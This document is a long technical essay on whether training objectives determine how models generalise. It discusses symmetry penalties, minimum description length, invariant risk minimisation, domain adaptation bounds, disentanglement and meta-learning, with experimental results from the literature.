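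He trained three transformers with this penalty and three without, all on 200,000 jets. Each had about 1.26 million parameters. He then replaced the W bosons in the test set with Z bosons, which behave similarly, and with top quarks, which produce quite different jets. Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a random non-gluon jet above a random gluon jet, so guessing would score 0.5.

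| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gluon or W boson | 0.9875 ± 0.0005 | 0.9850 ± 0.0002 |
| Gluon or Z boson | 0.9364 ± 0.0025 | 0.9429 ± 0.0078 |
| Gluon or top quark | 0.4177 ± 0.0495 | 0.5323 ± 0.0124 |

This experiment tests reading 1, since only the objective differs between the columns. On top quarks, the penalty changed generalisation by more than the variation between training runs, which supports a yes to reading 1. The practical gain was small. The classifiers went from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing on top quarks, and the improvement on Z bosons was within the variation between runs.

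Glowacki attributes the gain to simpler solutions. With the penalty, the greatest curvature of the loss around the solution was 8% of its value without the penalty, so the solution was much flatter. But he didn't compare the symmetry penalty with an arbitrary penalty of similar strength, so the experiment can't show whether the physics helped or whether any extra smoothing would have had the same effect.

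### Biases that no fixed penalty can express

Any deterministic learner's inductive bias can trivially be written as a penalty if the penalty may depend on the training data. The penalty is zero for the weights that the learner returns on that dataset and infinite for all others. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) mentions a penalty of this sort but sets it aside. Computing it requires running the learner first, so it explains nothing about what the learner prefers.

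The claim is more interesting for penalties chosen before seeing the data, as a prior is. Vardi and Shamir proved that it fails for such penalties even when the model is a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, trained on the squared error by gradient descent from zero with infinitesimal steps.

Their proof uses three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with the labels 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three perfectly for any s ≤ 0 and any γ ≥ 0. Gradient descent ends at s = 0 when γ = 0, about −0.04 when γ = 1, about −0.11 when γ = 2, and about −0.21 when γ = 5.

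Early in training, the unit gives the third input a positive output. That input's label is 0, so gradient descent lowers the third weight. Once the output reaches zero, the ReLU is flat, so the third example has no further influence and the third weight stops changing. How far it has fallen by then depends on γ.

A fixed penalty cannot reproduce this. The same weights (5, −1, s) fit the data in all four cases, and a fixed penalty would rank them in the same order each time. If all four endpoints minimise the penalty, they must have equal penalties. Vardi and Shamir extended this equality to all nonzero weights by rotating the inputs and rescaling the labels. The only fixed penalty consistent with gradient descent is therefore constant everywhere except possibly at zero, so it cannot account for gradient descent's clear preference among nonzero solutions.

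Gradient descent is still roughly biased toward a small norm, since the norm of the final weights is at most twice the smallest norm that fits the data. If the unit's activation function is strictly increasing, the bias corresponds exactly to the norm. Vardi and Shamir also studied a network with one hidden ReLU unit and found that a fixed penalty could capture only a balance between the sizes of its two layers, although that proof relies on an assumption they checked by simulation. Their results are for the squared error, so they don't conflict with the theorems that relate margins to norms for the logistic loss.

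Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion for convex losses, whose local minima are all global. For these losses, stochastic gradient descent provably does nearly as well on new examples as the best available solution, given enough training examples. Minimizing the training loss can fail on the same problems unless a suitable penalty is added. A hidden penalty would therefore be a natural explanation for the success of stochastic gradient descent.

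Dauber and colleagues' basic example has two weights and a loss that is lowest along the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. The loss is skewed, so gradient descent from the origin drifts to the right as it moves up. With very small steps it ends at about (0.19, 1), although (0, 1) is closer to the start. With another loss that also has minima at both points, gradient descent goes straight up to (0, 1). If it were minimising the same fixed penalty in both cases, that penalty would have to be equal at the two points. They generalised the example to show that, for any fixed penalty that is not constant away from zero and meets a mild continuity condition, there is a convex problem where stochastic gradient descent returns a solution even though another has no higher training loss and a strictly lower penalty.

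They then let the penalty depend on the data distribution, but not on the particular sample. They constructed a distribution in which each example pushes some of the weights in one of two random directions, so different samples lead to solutions that are far apart but have equal training losses. For any penalty, there is at least a one in ten chance that a very large set of solutions does as well as the chosen one on both training loss and penalty. This set is so varied that picking from it arbitrarily could lead to overfitting on some other convex problem. The penalty alone therefore cannot explain why stochastic gradient descent generalises.

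This last result requires the number of weights to grow in proportion to the number of examples. With few weights and many examples, a limit on the size of the weights is enough to explain generalisation. The problems are also artificial, so the result shows that a penalty can fail to explain generalisation, but not how often it does in practice.

### Penalising the length of a description

An objective may still be able to express a better bias than the optimiser's own. One candidate is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which minimises

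|H| + |D:H|.

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the model in some agreed code, and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data using the model's predictions. The second term is the log loss again. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first term is the negative logarithm of a prior, so the choice of code determines the objective's inductive bias.

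*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats a hypothesis class as a special case in which every predictor outside the class has infinite length. So an objective can express a hard bias as well as a soft one.

Description length differs from the size of the weights. Several of the studies below encode each weight as a fraction, and the length of the code depends on the number of binary digits in the numerator and denominator. The weight 0.1, or 1/10, takes 13 bits. The weight 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 57 bits, although a norm penalty would be lower for it because it is smaller. A network could memorise details of its training data in the digits of small weights like this one.

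Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, compared objectives on a language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. They built a small recurrent network by hand. It has three memory cells, counts up for each a and down for each b, and predicts the right probabilities for strings of any length. They also trained networks with the same architecture in 3,360 configurations. The best of these was trained on strings with up to 21 a's and handled strings with up to 72, but failed at 73.

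The ordinary log loss was about 0.358 for both the exact network and the best trained one. Another trained network reached 0.357, because a finite sample never matches the true probabilities exactly and a network can lower its loss by fitting the difference. Norm penalties favored the trained network, because the exact network uses weights of 127 and more to switch its internal gates fully on or off. With an absolute-value penalty and λ = 0.1, the lowest objective value was 250 near the exact network and 16.7 near the best trained one. With a squared penalty, the values were 37,200 and 42.3. Description length favored the exact network, with values of 3,920 near it and 5,880 near the trained one.

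Of the objectives Lan and colleagues mapped around the exact network, only description length had its minimum there. But they could check only a two-dimensional slice of the weight space, so a less accurate network with a lower description length might exist elsewhere.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six languages. Two require counting letters. Two consist of balanced brackets, one with a single type of bracket and the other with two. The fifth contains nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and the sixth contains simple English sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". A genetic search started with a population that included one exact network, then repeatedly mutated the networks and kept those that scored better on the objective. The last four columns show how far the selected network's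 log loss on test strings was above the theoretical optimum.

| Language | Exact network | Network selected by MDL | MDL | Absolute-value penalty | Squared penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 bits | 139 bits | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 bits | 241 bits | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One type of bracket | 113 bits | 113 bits | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
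| Two types of bracket | 579 bits | 327 bits | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 bits | 431 bits | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Simple English | 870 bits | 414 bits | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL gave the best result for every language, but it didn't always select an exact solution. For the language with two types of bracket, the selected network needs about 9 more bits than the exact one to encode the training data, but its own description is 252 bits shorter. If the encoding length grew in proportion to the amount of data, MDL would select the exact network only with about 29 times as much data. For simple English, the selected network gave some correct next symbols a probability of zero, and its score is finite only because Abudy and colleagues smoothed the probabilities. These results suggest that MDL prefers a rule close to the exact one when data are limited.

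### Objectives that are hard to minimise

Description length is hard to minimise in practice because it changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a smooth objective. In the code above, the weight 0.4 is 2/5 and takes 13 bits, while 0.4001 takes 55 bits. Abudy and colleagues used genetic search, and each search took up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores, for networks that are tiny by current standards. Their gradient descent runs finished in under an hour on a personal computer.

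Those gradient descent runs started from exact networks for three of the languages and used the ordinary objectives, and all of them drifted away from the exact solution. For one type of bracket, the gap from the optimum started at 0.8% and rose to 1.0% without a penalty, 5.0% with the absolute-value penalty and 4.4% with the squared one. Abudy and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot repair a flawed objective. But they tried only λ = 1 here, and a weaker penalty might have widened the gap less.

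Training can fail to find a solution even when the objective favours it. Shaw and colleagues constructed a smooth version of description length for transformers so that gradient descent could minimise it. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such solutions.

This limits the answer to reading 2. Data and objective determine how a learner generalises only if all the objective's minima make the same predictions and training reaches one of them. The two-weight model with a squared penalty meets both conditions, because its objective has a single minimum and gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches it from any starting point. In Shaw and colleagues' transformers, the objective ranked a good solution highly, but the optimiser and the starting point still determined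 what the network learned.

### Where the content of a penalty comes from

A description-length objective favors certain rules before training starts, because people choose the code and the units available to the search. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) followed an intuitive idea of simplicity, assigning 0 bits to a linear unit, 2 bits to one that squares its input, 4 bits to a ReLU and 8 bits to a unit that jumps from 0 to 1. Abudy and colleagues also gave the search special units for some languages. For the language with two types of bracket, they included units that compute remainders after division by 3, because the exact network used them.

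A code that suits counting can still mislead a learner that has few examples. When Lan, Geyer and colleagues trained an MDL network on 100 strings from the language aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, it got 68.6% of the predictable symbols right, while the best of 84 conventional configurations got 99.8%. With 500 strings, the MDL network reached 99.9%.

One could look for a code that needs no such choices. Shaw and colleagues prove that all codes of a certain universal kind, related to Solomonoff's prior, give the same minimum length up to a constant. But that constant can matter a lot for a small dataset. Another question is why short descriptions should predict well. *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?* points out that the aim is to predict correctly, not to find the shortest model.

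The same paper describes penalties that encode expert knowledge instead of a general preference for simplicity. In a Latin square, for instance, each symbol appears once in every row and column. A network that fills in missing entries can be penalized for breaking this rule, however complicated the network is. A fact about the domain justifies the penalty, as Norton's account requires.

Glowacki's penalty has this kind of support too, because physicists had tested Lorentz symmetry in many experiments before anyone trained a jet classifier. This matters for reading 3 because the penalty is part of the objective, but the reason to trust it comes from those experiments, not the 200,000 training jets. Glowacki could have written a penalty of the same form for a symmetry that does not hold in nature.

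## Training on several environments to find what stays stable

Glowacki could write a penalty for Lorentz symmetry because physicists already knew the symmetry. An engineer who doesn't know which relations are reliable could try to find out by comparing data sources. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an objective for this in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It uses data from several environments, which are sources or conditions that share some relations between input and label and differ in others. The aim is to find a predictor that relies only on the shared relations.

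### The causal assumption

Arjovsky and colleagues start with an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. The best linear predictor that uses both inputs gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best predictor that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in both.

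ERM on the pooled data relies mostly on X₂ because using it reduces the error. When σ² is 10, the mean squared error is about 0.9 with both inputs and 10 with X₁ alone. But if someone sets X₂ to a million in a new environment, regardless of Y, the ERM predictor is wrong by more than 900,000, while the predictor that uses only X₁ is as accurate as before.

The argument assumes that all environments share one system of causal equations. A new environment may replace the equation for any variable except Y and change the amount of noise in Y within limits, but the average of Y given its direct causes must stay the same. Under these assumptions, the predictor that uses only the direct causes of Y has the lowest worst-case error across all possible environments.

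### The constrained problem and the practical penalty

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which decides what to keep from the input, and a classifier w, which turns Φ(x) into a prediction. If Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier for Φ in every training environment.

For squared error and log loss, this constraint means that the average label for a given value of Φ(x) is the same in every environment where that value occurs. If Φ kept the colour of the ground, no single w would be best in every country, because the probability that an image with green ground shows a cow differs between countries.

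The problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains another minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w at the number 1, let f be the whole predictor, and minimise

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ(dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative shows whether scaling all the outputs of f up or down would lower the loss in environment e. A predictor that relies on the ground will usually be overconfident in one country and underconfident in another, so it receives a penalty. Two predictors with the same loss on the pooled data can therefore get different scores, which partly answers premise P3 of the sceptical argument.

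### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on a modified version of MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green to match the resulting label, with exceptions in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Shape therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in all three environments, while colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the training environments but only 10% in the test environment.

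| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible predictor from shape | 75% | 75% |

Without the label noise, shape would predict every label correctly, and the ordinary loss would already favour shape over colour. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that ERM makes sense when some predictor has no errors in any environment, though it may need data from many environments to find that predictor. A network trained on too few examples may still rely on misleading cues, which are often easier to learn than the intended ones.

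Changing the objective changed how the network generalised, so the result is a clear yes to reading 1. However, the selection of settings also contributed. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM, including λ, and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, one of which was the test environment.

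### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the constrained problem has the right solution. In their model, each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. The features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment.

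Suppose two environmental features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each have a noise variance of 1. In one country they average 3 and 1 for cows, and −3 and −1 for camels. In another they average 1 and 3 for cows, and −1 and −3 for camels. Each feature's relation to the label varies between the countries, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so a representation that keeps the animal's shape and this sum satisfies the constraint. It also has a lower training loss than one that keeps only the shape, so it scores better on IRM's objective. The sum would be misleading in a country where it averages −4 for cows.

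A third training country with averages of 2 and 1 for cows would rule out this combination, and no other combination of the two features would work. Each environment adds one equation that the combination must satisfy. When the input is a linear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, IRM finds the right predictor if and only if there are more environments than environmental features. Photographs probably have a great many environmental features, but the usual test datasets have only a few environments.

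Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear representation can capture what stays stable if it is trained on enough diverse environments. The proof requires many of them, just over 100 for an input with 100 dimensions and a representation of rank 10. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not extend the proof to non-linear representations.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show why the non-linear case is worse by constructing a predictor that uses only the invariant features when the environmental features are close to values typical of training, and otherwise behaves like ERM. For example, it might classify animals by shape when the background is familiar and by the background when it is not. With many environmental features, almost all the training data fall in the familiar region, so the penalty is close to zero. In a test environment far enough from the training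 ones, the predictor almost always behaves like ERM. If the environmental features' relation to the label is also reversed strongly enough, it gets nearly every answer wrong.

This proves that the objective hardly distinguishes the good predictor from the bad one. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find the bad one, which seems a strange rule for a network to learn. But if gradient descent didn't find it, that would be because of the network's architecture and optimiser rather than the objective, so for reading 2 the answer is still no.

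### A penalty that misses the invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem with the practical penalty that occurs even with unlimited data and no limits on the predictor's form. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's group and one for its colour. The penalty leads to the right predictor at the original noise levels. They then lowered the label noise to 10% and set the rate of colour exceptions to 20% and 25% in the training environments and 90% in the test environment.

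Labels here are +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The table gives the predictors' outputs when the shape indicates +1.

| Objective | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical penalty with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

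The practical version relies on colour even more than ERM does. In the first training environment, when the shape indicates +1, the average label is 0.946 if the colour agrees and 0.385 if it disagrees. The predictor's outputs are 0.956 and 0.294, so the first is too high and the second too low. Raising all the outputs would hurt in the first case and help in the second. These effects cancel, so the derivative is zero and the predictor avoids the penalty. They also cancel in the second environment. This predictor would violate the full constraint, which applies to each case separately.

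Adding more training environments with similar colour rates doesn't help, because the same predictor satisfies the penalty in all of them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these noise levels, IRM did about as well as ERM on the test, so the failure was milder in practice.

Even the full constraint, which requires exact invariance, may rule out every useful predictor on real samples, because random variation makes every relation differ slightly between datasets. A moderate λ allows such differences, but someone has to decide how much difference to allow.

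### The comparison with plain ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on IRM, ran the largest early comparison of such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared ERM with IRM and seven other methods for domain generalisation, the task of generalising to an unseen environment. Their test suite, DomainBed, contained seven image collections, including Coloured MNIST and the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues. They hid each environment in turn, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one, using 45,900 networks in total.

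Every method has hyperparameters, such as λ and the learning rate, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing them. All figures below are test accuracies in per cent.

| Data used to choose hyperparameters | ERM, all collections | IRM, all collections | Best method, all collections | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
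| Each training environment, held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point. On Coloured MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when its hyperparameters were chosen using data from the test environment. (These scores are averages over all three hidden environments, so they are not comparable with the earlier results.) The penalty could produce a better predictor, but choosing hyperparameters from the training environments alone did not find the settings that would do so.

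Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. Each rule relies on its own assumption about the test data. Validating on held-out training examples assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones, and holding out whole environments assumes that all environments come from a common distribution. So a designer who adds an invariance penalty needs a second assumption to set its strength.

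Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong results in this comparison partly to a larger network and to data augmentation, which randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured most of the images. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features.

Little had changed by 2025. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the effectiveness of ERM on pooled data a "persistent puzzle". It quotes a claim from the same year that ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ERM, beats all recent methods on DomainBed. The paper's own theory favours predictors that use information about the domain to adapt to it over a single predictor for all domains. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still treats the DomainBed result as pivotal and makes a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input. These findings concern average accuracy on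 standard benchmarks, so IRM may still help with a problem that fits its assumptions.

### Unlabelled data from the test domain

One might hope to do better by giving the learner inputs from the test domain without their labels. This is called unsupervised domain adaptation. *Maximum Density Divergence for Domain Adaptation* (2020) states a well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which holds for any function f in a hypothesis class:

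target error of f ≤ source error of f + distance between the domains + shared error.

The distance depends on how much the disagreement between functions in the class changes from one set of inputs to the other. The shared error is the error of the function that does best on both domains together. A learner can estimate the first two terms, but the third, the shared error, depends on target labels it doesn't have.

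Some methods reduce the distance between the source and target domains by training a representation in which the two look alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this cannot create labels where the source has no information. If the target inputs never occur in the source, the counting result applies, and the source data give no reason to prefer one labelling of them over another. Arjovsky and colleagues also note that matching the domains can enforce the wrong invariance, because the distribution of a genuine cause may differ between them.

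Adaptation can fail even when the domains overlap. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem that Ben-David and Ruth Urner proved in 2012. They assume that

- there are finitely many possible inputs, and one labelling function applies to both domains,
- the probability of an event in the source is at least half its probability in the target,
- the distance in the bound is zero, and
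- some function in the class has no errors on the target.

No algorithm can guarantee a low error with high probability unless its samples are large enough. The required size depends on the number of possible inputs, no matter how simple the hypothesis class is.

In one simple construction, a million inputs are split randomly into two halves, one labelled 0 and the other labelled 1. Source examples come from both halves, but target examples come from only one. The class contains just two functions, "always 0" and "always 1", so one of them is perfect on the target. The two functions disagree on every input in both domains, so the distance between the domains is zero. The learner only has to find out which half the target inputs come from, but unless one of those inputs also appears among the labelled source examples, it has to guess. With 250 examples from each domain, the chance of such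 an overlap is about 6%.

The labelling rule in this example is invariant, so invariance alone is not enough. The learner also needs an assumption that the label of one input indicates the label of another. Ben-David and Urner obtained a similar lower bound for labelling functions that change only gradually between inputs, so the learner may need a lot of data even with a smoothness assumption.

### Finding the factors without labels

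Another hope is to learn the data's underlying factors, such as an object's size and colour, before using any labels. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables corresponds to one factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning a disentangled representation from unlabelled data is impossible without inductive biases on both the models and the data. The theorem assumes at least two independent factors with a continuous distribution, and does not otherwise restrict how they generate the data.

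The proof idea is easiest to see with two factors, size s and colour c, that are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that generates images from u and v can convert them back into size s and colour c, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities. Yet changing u changes both size and colour. No amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is the real one. An objective that rewards independent variables can't either, because both pairs are independent. The same problem arises for other continuous distributions, because one can transform each factor into a normal one, mix them in this way and transform them back.

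Locatello and colleagues found in experiments that training methods produced the properties their objectives rewarded, but that identifying the well-disentangled models seemed to require labels. More disentangled models also didn't appear to need fewer examples to learn later tasks.

The theorem no longer applies when every factor is labelled, but generalisation can still fail. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods to identify factors such as shape, size and position in images. The methods included unsupervised and weakly supervised disentanglement, supervised networks with various architectures, and networks pretrained on large photograph collections. They trained the models on some factor values and tested them on others, for example training on small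 and medium objects and testing on large ones, or tested them on new combinations of familiar values.

All the methods did poorly when a factor had a value outside the training range, and the models tended to predict a value inside it. If only one factor was unfamiliar, they usually still identified the others correctly, so they had learned something about the separate factors. Performance fell further on more realistic images. Each model learned from a single training set, so the study doesn't test IRM. It does show that changing neither the objective nor the architecture was enough to solve the problem in these cases. The models are from 2021 and much smaller than current ones.

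### What the environments contribute

Training on several environments provides evidence about which relations vary, but using that evidence on new data requires assuming that the test conditions vary in the same way. Suppose we changed Coloured MNIST so that colour predicted the label with 80% accuracy in both training environments, while the accuracy of shape varied. IRM's objective would then favour keeping colour and discarding shape. If the test environment reversed the colours, IRM would fail because it relied on the relation that was stable in training, which is also why it succeeded in the original experiment.

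Someone also has to decide what counts as an environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset are useless as environments because they have the same distribution. They also note that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the relation one wants to find.

Kamath and colleagues show how strong the assumption about new environments has to be. They consider a family of environments in which the probabilities of inputs and labels depend on an adjustable parameter, such as the rate of colour exceptions. If this dependence is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough to identify which predictors are invariant across the family, because the relations can start to change just outside the training range. If it is analytic, meaning that its behaviour in any small range determines it everywhere, almost any two environments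 are enough, as long as there are finitely many inputs and labels. This result assumes the full constraint and exact knowledge of the training distributions.

The choice between a continuous and an analytic family depends on an assumption about unobserved environments, so the training data cannot settle it. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) notes that many earlier theories also start from explicit assumptions about how domains are related. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable and compare relying on them to trusting a scientific theory that has so far survived attempts to refute it. For reading 3, the comparison suggests that a justification could come from knowledge of the domain, as in Norton's account, rather than from the number of environments.

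## Learning the bias from many tasks

IRM compares data sources that share a single task. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, instead trains a system on many different tasks so that it acquires a bias it can use on new ones. For example, recognising any handwritten character is easier if the system ignores small shifts and rotations. An engineer could build this in, but the system might also learn it by training on many characters. Earlier training sets might then supply the preference that, according to premise P2 of the sceptical argument, one training set cannot.

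### Baxter's two-level model

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. A task is a distribution P of inputs and labels, and the tasks themselves come from a distribution Q. (Baxter calls Q an environment, but it is a distribution over tasks, not a data source of the kind IRM compares.)

The learner receives a family of hypothesis classes and has to choose one of them. The loss of a class H is

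L(H) = average, over tasks P from Q, of the lowest expected error on P of any function in H.

A class has a low loss if it contains a good function for most tasks, usually a different function for each. The learner doesn't know Q, so it takes n sample tasks with m examples of each, for each task finds the function in H that best fits the examples, and averages the training errors. Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough for the size of the family, with high probability L(H) exceeds this average by at most a chosen margin ε for every class H in the family at once.

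Suppose the family contains only the lines and the rigged cubics from the example with 19 inputs, and every task's true function is a line. A rigged cubic agrees with a line on at most three inputs, so four examples of any task rule out the cubics, and the learner chooses the lines. It then needs only two examples to identify the next task's function, while a learner that still allowed both classes could need four.

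Baxter also applied the theorem to neural networks in which all tasks share the early layers, with W weights in total, and each task has its own final layer, which combines k features. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed per task is of the order of

k + 1 + W/n.

With k = 10 and W = 10,000, this comes to 10,011 for a single task, 111 for each of 100 tasks and 12 for each of 10,000 tasks. The figure falls because examples from all the tasks are used together to learn the features. The full bound is far too loose to use in practice, since for ε = 0.1 it requires more than 53,000 tasks and at least 6,400 examples of each. Far fewer can be enough, as in an experiment Baxter describes where a measure of distance between images was learned from 400 Japanese characters and then successfully used to learn 2,600 others.

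The theorem assumes that new tasks come from the same Q as the training tasks. Even then, it limits only the average error across tasks. If L(H) is 0.05, as many as one task in ten could have a best possible error of 0.5.

It also assumes that someone has supplied a suitable family, which Baxter calls the learner's "hyper-bias". If no class in the family suits the tasks, the learner cannot find a good one. If the family's only class contains all possible functions, its loss is as low as possible, but choosing it doesn't help with the next task. Baxter argues that a good hyper-bias is often far easier to choose than a good bias. An engineer who doesn't know which features matter can still guess that some set of features exists and that a neural network could represent it.

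### Log loss and Bayesian prediction

A newer kind of meta-learning trains a single network to predict sequences, each of which comes from a different task. On a new task, the network keeps its weights fixed and adapts its predictions to the part of the sequence it has already received. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Suppose that task θ has probability p(θ) in training. For any given past, the average log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies with which each symbol follows that past in the training distribution. These frequencies are

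p(y | past) = Σ p(θ | past) × p(y | θ, past),

where the sum is over all tasks. A Bayesian whose prior is p(θ) would make exactly this prediction. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) relies on this result to train a model on nothing but synthetic languages, with a new language for every sequence. The model never receives a description of the language, so it can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the symbols so far.

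Recurrent networks can come close to this ideal. According to *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020), their internal activity tracks the statistics of the past that matter for prediction. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) adds that meta-learning can produce a nearly optimal learner even when the exact Bayesian calculation is intractable.

A coin example shows what kind of bias this gives. Half the training coins land heads with probability 0.2, and half with probability 0.8. Every head makes the second kind four times as probable relative to the first, and every tail does the reverse. If d is the number of heads minus the number of tails so far, the ideal prediction for heads is

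0.2 + 0.6 × 4ᵈ / (1 + 4ᵈ).

The predicted probability of heads is 0.5 before the first flip, 0.68 after one head and 0.76 after two. The learner can adapt this quickly because the training tasks have ruled out all other coins.

After 100 flips of a fair coin, d is at least 4 in size about 76% of the time, and this predictor's prediction is then within 0.003 of 0.2 or 0.8. More flips make the predictions worse, because d tends to move further from zero. The table compares this predictor with one whose prior is spread evenly over all possible biases, giving the total log loss of each on two sequences of 100 flips.

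| Sequence | Prior on 0.2 and 0.8 only | Even prior on all biases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 heads, 20 tails | 73.2 bits | 75.5 bits |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 132.2 bits | 103.0 bits |

Always predicting 0.5 would give a loss of 100 bits on either sequence, so on the fair coin the trained predictor does much worse than one that learns nothing. The even prior would have avoided most of this extra loss, but it would have added 2.3 bits on a typical training sequence. The training objective includes those 2.3 bits but not the improvement on fair coins. An engineer who wants the broader bias has to put other coins into the training set.

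A real network might not behave like the ideal predictor here. The expected penalty for a wrong prediction is proportional to how often the preceding sequence of flips occurs in training, and only about one training sequence in 60 billion would have exactly 50 heads in 100 flips. The objective therefore has almost no effect on the network's predictions for such sequences. Those predictions depend on how the architecture and optimiser extend what the network learned from common sequences. So for reading 2, the data and objective determine the bias across typical training tasks but, in practice, not elsewhere.

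### Distilling a prior into a network

If the training tasks act as a prior, a designer could choose the prior first and then generate tasks from it. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* for formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule. They started from a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi that can learn many such languages from ten or fewer examples. Its prior favours languages that have short definitions built from a few basic operations, such as joining or repeating strings. McCoy and Griffiths sampled languages from a similar prior and used them to meta-train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network.

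Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) finds good starting weights for a network. In each episode, a copy of the network trains briefly on strings from one language and then predicts other strings from that language. MAML then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy would do better after the same training.

In the two-weight model, training on the input (1, 2) did not change the prediction for (2, −1), which depended only on the starting weights. Suppose that many tasks share this training input and that their true labels for (2, −1) average 6. With the squared error, MAML moves the starting weights to values that predict 6 for (2, −1), such as (3, 0), so the model begins the next task with a sensible guess for that input.

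McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 languages kept out of meta-training. It learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian model, while the same network without meta-training needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most 2.5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days.

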